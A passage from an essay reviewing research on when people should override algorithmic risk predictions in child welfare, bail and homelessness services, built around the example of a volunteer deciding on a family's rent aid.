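These calculations assume that someone knows how closely each source tracks the outcome. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a decision-maker who understands their own judgement but is unsure how well an AI's predictions match the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a way of using the AI that can't do worse than ignoring it, whatever the AI's true quality within some plausible range.

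Such a strategy exists if the AI has at least some minimum relationship with the truth, and if its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do go together, the strategy exists only when

γ < δ × (the noisy share of the variation in the person's judgements),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. Someone whose own judgement is already precise therefore has little room to benefit safely from an AI that makes similar mistakes.

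The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, which fits the Marshes better. An agency can check whether its model's 30% is calibrated, but the meaning of an aunt's offer is uncertain. Byun and Wilder give the uncertain source the smallest weight that seems plausible. A volunteer who is confident only that offers are at least 1.5 times as common among families who don't return should use 1.5, which lowers the estimated risk from 30% to 22%. Refusing is then right even if the offer is much stronger evidence than that. If the volunteer can't rule out that offers make no difference, the volunteer should keep the 30%.

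Shared errors may well be common. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which newer systems have since overtaken. On questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. On the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. Instructing the AI to take a contrarian view reduced these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34 respectively. Even so, combining the human and AI forecasts barely improved on a calibrated version of the human forecasts. If a family hid a large debt, both a model and a volunteer could judge it safe, and their agreement would be misleading.

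### Searching a narrative for what the model missed

An agency could use a language model instead of volunteers to find the useful facts. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a text alongside an existing prediction and list only the facts that add information to the prediction.

The training needs past cases, each with a text, a prediction and a known outcome. A language model first lists the facts in the texts and marks which cases contain each one. A regression then estimates how likely the outcome is, given the prediction and any combination of facts. For each case, the researchers pick the smallest set of facts that would most improve the decision, and train the model to name them. Finally, they let the model try different answers and reward it according to how much the facts improve on the prediction. It gets no reward for facts that aren't in the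 text, which discourages it from inventing them.

In an experiment with 232 online participants, the method helped people without special training judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a large group of raters. Every participant saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group. The table shows how often participants were right with different kinds of extra help.

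| Extra help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Facts that predict the answer, chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A second, more informative prediction | 48.2% |
| Facts that add to the recommendation | 60.9% |

The second prediction was the most informative of these, but it did not help. People apparently found it easier to use a named fact than to work out what a second bare prediction added to the first. This gives some reason to expect case narratives to help, though predicting a majority opinion is a different task from predicting whether a family will lose its home.

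Two physicians who reviewed the method's output on chest X-ray reports mostly found the facts relevant, but in one case the system had missed a patient's history of heart problems, which one of the physicians considered important. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards facts that appear in too few cases for it to estimate their effect reliably. A system like this, trained on enough shelter narratives, could learn how much a relative's offer of a room usually matters. It would still miss a rare but important fact, like the broken leg, and the volunteer would have to notice it without the system's help.

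## What people find in a case narrative that the model lacks

To use a fact like the aunt's offer, the Marshes' volunteer has to notice it in the narrative and realise that the model doesn't have it. One experiment has tested whether untrained people can do this. The other evidence comes from professionals in child protection and homelessness services, who know much more about such families than a volunteer.

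### Novices screening reports of child maltreatment

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener at the local agency recommends whether to investigate. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised online experiment that gave novices this task. Participants saw an AI model's predictions and case narratives that the model had no access to. The training was quick practice at making these decisions with the AI's help, without affecting any real family.

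With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The researchers also read participants' explanations of their decisions and found that people had used the narratives to learn when to rely on the AI's predictions.

Kawakami and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance don't suit child protection, because those measures require a right answer that fits both the outcome the model predicts and the decision-maker's goal. But a model may predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while a screener wants to know whether the child is in danger now. Kawakami and colleagues propose a standard called critical use, which is how well people weigh a prediction against knowledge that the model lacks. Like Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance, it is based on how someone decides rather than how the case turns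 out.

This is the most direct evidence that lay people can find relevant context in a narrative, but comparing them with experienced workers tests this only indirectly. A novice who wanted to investigate every reported injury might disagree with the model in many of the same cases as a professional, without knowing which injuries are suspicious. The professionals may also be wrong, and the novices had practice that a charity volunteer may never get.

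### Colorado caseworkers and a score from 1 to 20

Researchers rarely get to hear professionals discuss a prediction during a real decision. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The meetings covered 207 of these reports, known as referrals.

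The county had recently introduced a model that scores each child from 1 to 20 based on the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. At the time, children scoring below 9 had a risk of less than 5%, and those scoring 20 had a risk of 35%. The model used 460 facts from child-welfare and public-benefit records but nothing from the new referral. In a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score.

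Each team spent about ten minutes on average looking up the family's history, going through the new report and discussing it. Teams with the score were told to check it only after reaching an initial view. The Marshes' volunteer instead sees the 30% before reading about the aunt.

When the score matched the team's decision, caseworkers accepted it and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score.

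Scores in the middle of the range had little influence. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". A team that was unsure about a complicated referral looked up the score and got an 8, but it didn't help them decide. Although an 8 is in the middle of the range, it meant a risk of less than 5%. The screen showed the percentage for every score, yet caseworkers discussed only the score. The Marshes' volunteer is better off, with a probability and a cut-off to compare it with.

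Caseworkers paid most attention to scores that surprised them, and then usually looked for faults in the model instead of reconsidering their decision. They complained that the model relied too heavily on the past. A team dropped a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers also suspected the model of giving some facts too much weight. When a report mentioned parents who had "been sober for two weeks", the team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol".

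They also complained that the model lacked context. In a second referral with a score of 19, this time for suspected neglect, a caseworker argued that the child didn't sound malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. The team decided not to investigate.

Some of these explanations were wrong about the model. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. One reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's history contained only a drunk-driving charge, which the model could not have taken into account. The caseworker was still right that the score did not reflect the family's more recent troubles. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training on the tool, though some admitted they hadn't read the materials. A volunteer could easily make similar mistakes. The Marshes' table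 shows only some of the 35 facts behind the 30%, so a fact missing from the table may still be in the model.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked crucial details. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The second referral alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. The team had planned to take no further action, but after seeing a score of 20 they alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two. In both cases, caseworkers reconsidered a gap in their information because of the score. Some of the 207 referrals went to teams without the score, so the rate of change among teams that had it was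 somewhat higher than two in 207.

A regression found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate, but the estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could plausibly go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher. The transcripts are better evidence that scores rarely changed anyone's mind, although they come from one county, soon after it adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

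The model lacked the details of the new report in every case, but caseworkers objected to this only when the model disagreed with the team. The missing information was a real limitation, but caseworkers also used it as a convenient reason to keep a decision they had already made.

### Professionals can ask for more

Five years after Allegheny County introduced a similar tool, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. They found that four things guided how much these workers relied on the tool:

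- what they knew about the case beyond the model's data
- what they believed the tool could do compared with themselves
- pressure and incentives from the organisation
- differences between what the tool predicted and what they were trying to decide

Supervisors had to go through a special override process to drop a case with a score of 18 or more, so some may have followed high scores just to avoid it. That reason has nothing to do with the context of a case, and it is easy to mistake for confidence in the model. The tool was still a source of tension for many workers. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance in Colorado, but Colorado's tool was new.

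The Allegheny workers could also get information that wasn't yet written down. Screeners spoke to the people making the reports, and supervisors could send a report back if it had too little detail. The Marshes' volunteer can't phone the aunt to ask how serious the quarrels were. Evidence from professionals therefore probably overstates how much context a lay person can get from a page of text.

Staff in homelessness services also want more than a number. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 months of research at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, a Canadian emergency shelter that serves nearly 7,000 people a year. The researchers and staff designed a tool for browsing the shelter's records, which a committee then used in weekly meetings about people temporarily barred from the shelter,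 for instance for hurting someone with a weapon. The committee discussed what had happened and whether the bar was justified. It could shorten the bar or replace it with a condition, such as speaking to a supervisor before coming back in.

Masrani and colleagues found that staff were reluctant to let data systems make decisions about vulnerable people, and they describe a continuum in how far staff will let data decide. They also cite earlier studies in which homelessness workers sometimes appreciated the apparent objectivity of numbers but valued case notes because they helped them understand what a client needed. Because the Calgary tool made no predictions, the study helps explain why staff want to know the story behind a record, but it can't show how often that story leads them to override a score.

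### Six kinds of context

These professionals used roughly six kinds of facts. Lay readers could recognise some of them from the text alone, but others require local or professional knowledge.

Of the information a model can lack, the current allegation is the easiest to recognise. In one Colorado referral, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother. A caseworker said the team would investigate whatever the score, and guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had had no history. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes another child-protection agency, whose model could not use the text of new referrals because the text never reached the state's servers. The agency's teams listened to the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score. A lay reader who knew that a model used only past records would see at once that it had missed a new injury.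 Deciding whether the injury justifies an investigation is harder, because the threshold depends on the law and the agency's practice.

Causes and intentions are harder to identify. The cuts that made one Colorado team reconsider could have come from abuse or from scratching. A lay reader can use a cause that the narrative mentions, such as the bakery cutting Ms Marsh's hours, but may not think of one that it leaves out. *Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse* (2016) describes a model that flagged children's files for possible abuse at a Dutch youth health service. A specialist who reviewed a sample of the flagged files concluded that one child had autism and another had a severe speech delay. Someone without training could have read the same files and suspected abuse.

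Caseworkers worried that a model based on historical records would miss recent changes, such as a divorce or a parent's decision to stop taking medication. People notice such changes easily but find it hard to judge how much they matter. To estimate how much two weeks of sobriety lowers the risk, for example, a person needs some idea of how often people relapse, which an addiction counsellor has and most volunteers don't.

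Support from other people or services can also mislead a lay reader. Caseworkers justified four decisions not to investigate by noting that the family already had contact with social workers or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. A volunteer would probably conclude from this that the children were safer. But state rules also allowed caseworkers to address new concerns within an open assessment, so dropping a referral did not always mean ignoring it. Similarly, the volunteer can see that the aunt has a spare room to offer, but a housing worker might also ask whether her lease allows three more people to live there.

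Judging an informant's credibility depends heavily on experience. The Colorado caseworkers trusted doctors, nurses and police officers, and often doubted young children and adults going through a divorce. A lay reader could notice that an accusation came from an estranged husband, if the narrative mentioned it, but wouldn't know how often such accusations turn out to be true. The caseworkers' rules of thumb could also be wrong, and Eiermann and colleagues did not test them. Credibility also affects a model's inputs, and Masrani and colleagues note that inaccurate answers from clients are a common problem with the data behind homelessness algorithms.

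Lay readers are least likely to recognise the limits on what services can do. Caseworkers in Colorado knew which kinds of therapy, counselling and addiction treatment might be available to a family. In Calgary, staff had to consider that anyone they barred in winter would lose life-saving warmth. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* found that many models describe clients without connecting those descriptions to the services they need for stable housing. A narrative may have the same gap. The Marshes' narrative, for example, doesn't mention whether any landlord nearby would accept the programme's money, and a volunteer from another town would have no reason to ask.

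Lay people have some of the knowledge that caseworkers use. Eiermann and colleagues include in it common-sense ideas about how children of different ages normally behave, which a parent might apply as well as a professional. They also found that caseworkers consider facts in combination. For example, regular drinking alone didn't call for an investigation, but driving a child while drunk did, and a volunteer would see that difference too. Common sense varies, though, and a volunteer who has never been short of money may misjudge what is normal in a family that is.

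### Omissions and bias in narratives

A narrative contains only what its writer knew and chose to include. In Colorado, the people who reported maltreatment often didn't know key details about the child or the family, or failed to mention them. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) found omissions and contradictions in caseworkers' notes and warned that a single narrative gives one person's view, which may be biased.

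Wording matters too. The Marshes' narrative mentions the aunt's offer first and the quarrels second. Another writer might have put, "Ms Marsh has a difficult relationship with her aunt but may move in with her." Both versions fit the same facts, but the second would probably make refusing the rent money feel riskier. A volunteer who sees only one version can't tell how much of their impression comes from the family's situation and how much from the writer's wording.

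Readers can also infer less from a missing detail when writers are less thorough. In the earlier example of 100 families with a predicted risk of 30%, three of the 31 with an offer of a room returned to the shelter, as did 27 of the 69 without one (39%). Suppose that writers mention only a random half of the offers. The narratives that mention no offer would then describe about 85 families, of whom between 28 and 29 would return, or 34%. A missing offer should therefore raise the estimate by about four points, instead of the nine points it would if writers mentioned every offer.

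*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a tool that more than 30 US states have adopted, with notes by caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match the family risk described in the notes. This suggests that a reader can learn something from the notes that the score doesn't provide, but it doesn't show which was more accurate. Caseworkers might have scored families carelessly, or written notes to justify decisions they had already made.

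### Giving the narrative to the model

If narratives contain useful facts, an agency could train its model on the narratives and remove much of the human reader's advantage. Researchers have tried this for at least a decade, with mixed results.

A Dutch model from 2016 learned from the judgements of about 500 professionals to detect possible abuse from the text in children's files. A specialist reviewed 29 files in which the model disagreed with the official record. In 20, the model had flagged abuse that the record did not show, and she ruled out abuse in two of these. In the other nine, professionals had presumed abuse and the model had not flagged it. She agreed with the model in four of those and with the professionals in five. The model had evidently picked up some errors in the records, though this was one person's opinion of a small sample. The researchers arranged the review mainly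 to help staff accept the model, and did not treat it as a test of accuracy.

For *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, researchers trained models on a US agency's risk assessments, with and without caseworkers' notes, to predict how children's time in care would end. The notes did not predict these outcomes. But using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, the researchers found information in the notes about people's motives and experiences that was missing from the risk assessments.

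One explanation is that a detail can help someone understand a family without helping to predict what will happen to it. If so, lay readers might override a prediction because of a vivid detail that has no bearing on the outcome. Another explanation is that the methods were too crude. A topic model can detect that a note is about relatives but may not distinguish an aunt who offers a room from one who has just asked the family to leave. The study can't rule out either explanation, so it doesn't show that the notes had no predictive value.

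Language models can make that distinction much more easily. Lukmanjaya and colleagues (2025), writing about AI analysis of child maltreatment narratives, describe one classifier that outperformed human reviewers by 10%. They also warn that omissions and inconsistent writing limit what any such system can extract. Even a better model would miss the aunt's offer if nobody had written it down.

Finding the facts that matter to a particular decision may be harder than labelling a text. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (January 2026) reports that language models could trace themes across a set of case notes but could not correctly pick out the notes that bore on the goals of a case. Models have improved considerably since then, so current ones may do better. The COMPLLLM method avoids part of this problem by using past outcomes to learn which facts add to a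 prediction, but it needs thousands of narratives with known outcomes, which few agencies are likely to have.

An agency that starts using narratives as input should tell the people who read its predictions, so that they don't count facts like the aunt's offer twice.

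## Whether overriding on context improves decisions

Someone can find a relevant fact in a narrative and still make a worse decision because of it. The studies that track the outcomes of such decisions all involve professionals, so they can only indicate an upper limit on how well lay people would do. Caseworkers know more than the Marshes' volunteer and can ask questions. If even they gain little by overriding predictions, a volunteer probably gains less.

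### Missing outcomes

If the volunteer refuses the Marshes, the agency can check two years later whether they came back. But if the volunteer pays the rent and the family stays away, nobody can tell whether they would have managed without the money. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") are recorded. It makes overrides hard to judge, since the records don't show what would have happened if the decision-maker had followed the prediction.

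Bail decisions leave the same gap. The court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing or gets arrested again, which researchers call misconduct, only if the judge releases that person. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, a judge releases 80, and 14 of those 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. An algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of them are people the judge released. The algorithm's misconduct rate is unknown because the other ten stayed in jail.

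In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the misconduct rate that would result from following the algorithm. They used records from a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns defendants to judges roughly at random, so the judges see similar people but release different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants the algorithm would release, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 11% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending a straight line through these figures gives 15% for a judge who released everyone in the group, which is the algorithm's rate. The judge in the example has therefore raised misconduct from 15% to 17.5% by overriding. The comparison has to hold the release rate fixed, because a stricter judge would see less misconduct just from jailing more people.

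The researchers repeated this analysis at each judge's own release rate and found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by deciding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

The straight line is an assumption, but the results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest. They were also similar when the researchers analyzed missed hearings and new arrests separately. The law lets these judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily defend a bad override by saying they had a different goal.

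### The judges who beat the algorithm

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they weren't more selective in any obvious way. They also had about as many years of experience.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a new model that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts available to both the judges and the algorithm. The model reflected the judges' usual standards but not anything else they noticed in court. The better judges outperformed the model, so the extra information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual standards to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else.

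Weaker judges gave too much weight to poor predictors, such as an out-of-state address. Dramatic events also swayed them easily. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In the researchers' survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

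The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the only notable difference in background. Professional experience can evidently teach people the wrong lessons, so lay people might do better than professionals. But a volunteer could easily make the weaker judges' mistakes, for example by refusing the Marshes because the last family with a helpful aunt did well.

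### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County seem to have used their discretion better, though researchers judged them by different standards. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a software fault in the county's child-protection tool. From the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed the wrong score for some calls. After the county discovered the fault, the researchers could compare the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones.

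Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Dropping a call that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation required a supervisor's approval, yet staff investigated 57% of the calls marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked calls. They were better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators offered services in more than half of the underscored cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

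The study avoids the problem of missing outcomes by using the corrected score as its standard, since every call has one whether or not anyone investigated it. But a decision can agree with that score and still fail to protect a child. The figures on services measure protection more closely, though they cover only the calls that staff chose to investigate.

It is also unclear whether context had much to do with it. Staff could look up a family's history in the county's database, which still contained the correct entries, so they may have caught many of the errors by checking the model's inputs against it. They had learned to read those entries before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. The Marshes' volunteer has no database to check, but could still notice if a table listed no hotline calls and the narrative beside it described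 two.

Someone who overrides the Marshes' 30% because of the aunt's offer is judging that prediction to be too high. Allegheny's staff showed little sign of recognising when scores were too high, except among the very highest scores.

### A smaller racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the same county's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating the family of every child who scored 15 or more. The table shows the share of children in each group whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated under that policy.

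| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The reduction from 20 points to 9 is relative to a policy the county never used. Compared with their own earlier decisions, staff narrowed the gap by only about two points, and other changes at the time could explain that. The tool's gap is also unusually large at a cut-off of 15, although staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off the researchers tried.

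Staff didn't simply investigate fewer Black families. They overruled the hypothetical policy in both directions and for both groups, but the overrides were uneven. They dropped 22% of Black children and 18% of white children whom the tool alone would have investigated. Going the other way, they investigated 13% of Black children and about 20% of white children whom it would have dropped. (All four figures are shares of every child in that group.)

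The researchers knew whether each child was investigated, so they could measure the gap in investigation rates without knowing any outcomes. But they needed outcomes to judge whether narrowing the gap was right, because it may reflect biased reporting or a real difference in how many children need help.

When Cheng and colleagues did use outcomes, they found that staff were right 46.5% of the time and that the tool alone would have been right 51% of the time. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed from home or reported again soon afterwards, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The selective-labels problem affects this comparison, because the researchers had to grade the tool's hypothetical decisions using events that followed the staff's real ones. Only the agency can remove a child, and investigating a family makes removal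 more likely.

The evidence from bail and child protection therefore conflicts less than it first appears. In both, most people seem to have been worse than the algorithm at predicting the outcome it was built to predict. The case for discretion in Allegheny rests on fairness, on catching faulty scores, and on whether that was the right outcome to predict.

### A trial with hospital records

The strongest evidence on children's welfare comes from the field experiment in *Better Together*. Over 17 months in a large Colorado county, the researchers randomized whether the teams screening reports about 4,681 children could see a risk score. They then counted the children's later hospital visits. Hospitals across the state record these visits whether or not anyone investigates the family, so the researchers could measure outcomes after either decision.

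Children had 21% fewer admissions for injuries if the team could see the score, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.068). An index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a difference about nine times as large as this fall.

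Teams with the score chose different families to investigate but, surprisingly, didn't investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. The children they left alone later suffered less harm than those that teams without the score left alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children that teams with the score sent them to see, compared with 6% for teams without it.

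The researchers think the score helped because it summed up a family's history, which left the team free to think about what had changed. Teams that could see the score mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the improvement came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty. The researchers' explanation is plausible but hard to confirm because the notes vary in quality. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded teams to consider the family's past.

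If the explanation is right, a prediction and a narrative can make each other more useful even when the decision-maker doesn't follow the prediction. The Marshes' volunteer could similarly use the 30% as a summary of the recorded facts and have more attention left for the aunt.

The trial tells us less about whether the teams' overrides beat the algorithm, because it had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. The law requires some investigations whatever the score. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. This meant guessing two kinds of missing outcome:

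- **Investigated by the team but not by the algorithm:** they assumed that leaving these children alone would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm.
- **Investigated by the algorithm but not by the team:** they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did better than this generous estimate for the algorithm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial is stronger evidence that a score helps professionals who have context than that their context improves decisions beyond what the score achieves alone.

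The paper does look closely at one kind of override, in which the team decided not to investigate a child with the highest possible score. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. Teams that saw the score still declined to investigate many of the highest-scoring children, but they made better choices about which ones.

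Other agencies may not see the same benefit. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western US where teams could see a similar score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but had no effect on higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time.

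### Testing discretion without a trial

Most agencies have neither randomised scores nor randomly assigned judges. Two studies looked for signs of useful discretion in ordinary records instead.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. They adapted a test by Alur and others. They paired students with nearly identical records, then swapped the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeated the swapping many times. If advisers' actions carried no information about students' results beyond the records, the swapped actions should fit those results as well as the real ones do.

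For five of the 20 types of action, the real data fit better. These five made up 67% of the advisers' actions, and the researchers call them "potentially" expert. The qualification matters because advice, unlike a prediction, can change the outcome. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to enrol again the next term. The advisers may have picked out the students a schedule would help, or students who already meant to return may have asked for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and results, however many students the records cover.

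Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers were helping students with troubles that the records didn't show. The advisers' notes about personal circumstances and money problems partly support this explanation. But the researchers matched students mainly on information from when they first enrolled, so advisers who only reacted to last term's grades could produce the same pattern without knowing anything that an up-to-date model would lack.

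In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied decisions made between 2007 and 2014 by homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis, who had no risk scores. The researchers fitted very short decision rules to the caseworkers' assignments and counted the 3,065 of 12,546 decisions that departed from the rules as discretionary.

In 688 cases, a household got transitional housing when the rules implied an emergency shelter. The researchers estimated how much this reduced each household's chance of returning to homelessness, then compared the average reduction with that of 1,000 random groups of the same size. The reduction was clearly larger for the households the caseworkers chose. Another 749 households got a shelter when the rules implied transitional housing, and they lost no more than random groups would have. Without seeing any predictions, caseworkers seem to have given extra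 help to households that benefited from it more than average.

Again, this may not have been due to context. Each household received only one service, so Pokharel and colleagues estimated its outcome under the other service with the model by Kube and colleagues that also produced the Marshes' 30%. That model uses only the recorded facts, so it can't detect a benefit that depends on something like an aunt's offer, and unrecorded differences between households can distort its comparisons of services. A more complex model also predicted the caseworkers' assignments very well from the records (AUC of about 0.94), so much of what the short rules missed probably came from caseworkers reading the same facts more carefully.

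### How a volunteer's position compares

The professionals had very different amounts of information and feedback. The override rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because each study defined an override differently.

| Setting | Information beyond the prediction | Feedback | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | What the judge learned about the defendant | Misconduct by people released, but not by people jailed | Frequent |
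| Allegheny County | The call and the family's full records | Later reports and some investigation results | About 36% of children, using a cut-off of 15 |
| Colorado trial | The new allegation, records and colleagues' views | Later reports about the same child | No recommendation to depart from |
| Georgia State | Repeated conversations with the student | Grades and enrolment each term | No recommended action to depart from |
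| St. Louis | Direct contact with the household | Some households came back | 24%, from simple rules |

Like these people, the volunteer can act on facts that the model lacks, which here come from the narrative. But the volunteer can't look up records or question anyone, and has no earlier cases to learn from.

The volunteer also decides alone. In Colorado, a team of about five had to agree on every decision, and in Allegheny a supervisor reviewed each screener's recommendation. Neither study isolates the effect of working together, but colleagues can challenge a weak reason for overriding the prediction.

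The size of the information gap also matters. The child-protection models had no data on the new allegation, which was the reason a decision was needed. The aunt's offer adds much less to what the Marshes' table already contains. Of the five settings, I think bail is most like the volunteer's, because one person works alone with private information of uncertain value. Overriding also did the most visible damage in bail.

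Judges face pressures that volunteers don't, but volunteers may have less reason to take care. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because it shielded judges from some of the blame if a release went badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

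The rent programme could check some of its volunteers' overrides without any of these methods, because it can see what happens to the families they refuse. If volunteers refuse families with a predicted risk above 25% and more than a quarter of those families come back, the refusals were a mistake on average by the programme's own rule. Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge. If a volunteer pays for a family with a predicted risk of 10% and the family stays housed, the volunteer may have spotted a danger the model missed, or may have spent a year's rent on a family that would have stayed housed anyway.

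## Disagreeing with the goal rather than the prediction

The outcomes of refused families show whether volunteers judged the risk well, but only if the volunteers were trying to follow the programme's rule. Suppose two volunteers, Ana and Ben, both refuse the Marshes the rent money. Ana thinks the aunt's offer cuts the family's risk to 15%. Ben accepts the 30% prediction but thinks families who have waited longer should come first. The agency would record the two overrides identically.

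Ana thinks the score is wrong about this family, while Ben thinks it is right but shouldn't decide the matter. Different evidence would change their minds. If 30 of every 100 families with an offer like the aunt's came back, Ana ought to pay, but that would give Ben no reason to. Knowing which fact a volunteer used isn't always enough to tell the two kinds of override apart. A volunteer could treat the aunt's room as a reason to expect the Marshes to stay housed, or as a reason to think they have a weaker claim than a family with no relatives.

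### Two families and one place

Suppose a shelter has one open place in transitional housing, and the Marshes and another family, the Coles, both want it. The family that doesn't get it stays in the emergency shelter. A model predicts each family's chance of returning to homelessness within two years.

| Family | Without the place | With the place | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
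| Cole | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Two people who believe all four estimates can still choose different families. One might choose the Coles because they are in more danger without help, while the other chooses the Marshes because they would probably stay housed. *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) calls the first choice vulnerability-oriented and the second outcome-oriented.

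In their terms, a vulnerability-oriented person picks the household with the highest risk without the place, and an outcome-oriented person picks the one with the lowest risk with it. Ranking households by benefit, or how far the place would lower their risk, also puts the Marshes first here. But if the place would lower the Coles' risk by 25 points, to 45%, housing them would lead to 0.75 expected returns, compared with 0.80 for housing the Marshes. An outcome-oriented person would still choose the Marshes, because their risk with the place would be lower, so the outcome-oriented choice does not always prevent the most homelessness.

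### Three tasks with Missouri shelter data

Kube and colleagues tested how lay people make this choice in the experiment with 458 Mechanical Turk workers mentioned earlier. They paid the workers $3 each to judge households from the homelessness records of St. Louis, Missouri. The predictions came from the same kind of model as the Marshes' 30%, but participants saw them only as low, medium or high. Everyone did three tasks in the same order:

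1. **Predicting returns.** Participants read short tables of facts about households and guessed whether each had a low, medium or high chance of returning. Half had first studied ten examples labelled with the model's predictions. The other half had studied the same examples without labels.
2. **Choosing with household facts.** Participants saw ten pairs of households and decided which of each pair should get transitional housing. Half saw only the facts, and half also saw the model's predictions for each household with and without the place. In every pair, one choice was vulnerability-oriented and the other outcome-oriented.
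3. **Choosing from predictions alone.** Participants chose between 12 more pairs, this time with no household facts. The researchers told a third of them to put the neediest first, told another third to make the most efficient choice, and gave the rest no goal.

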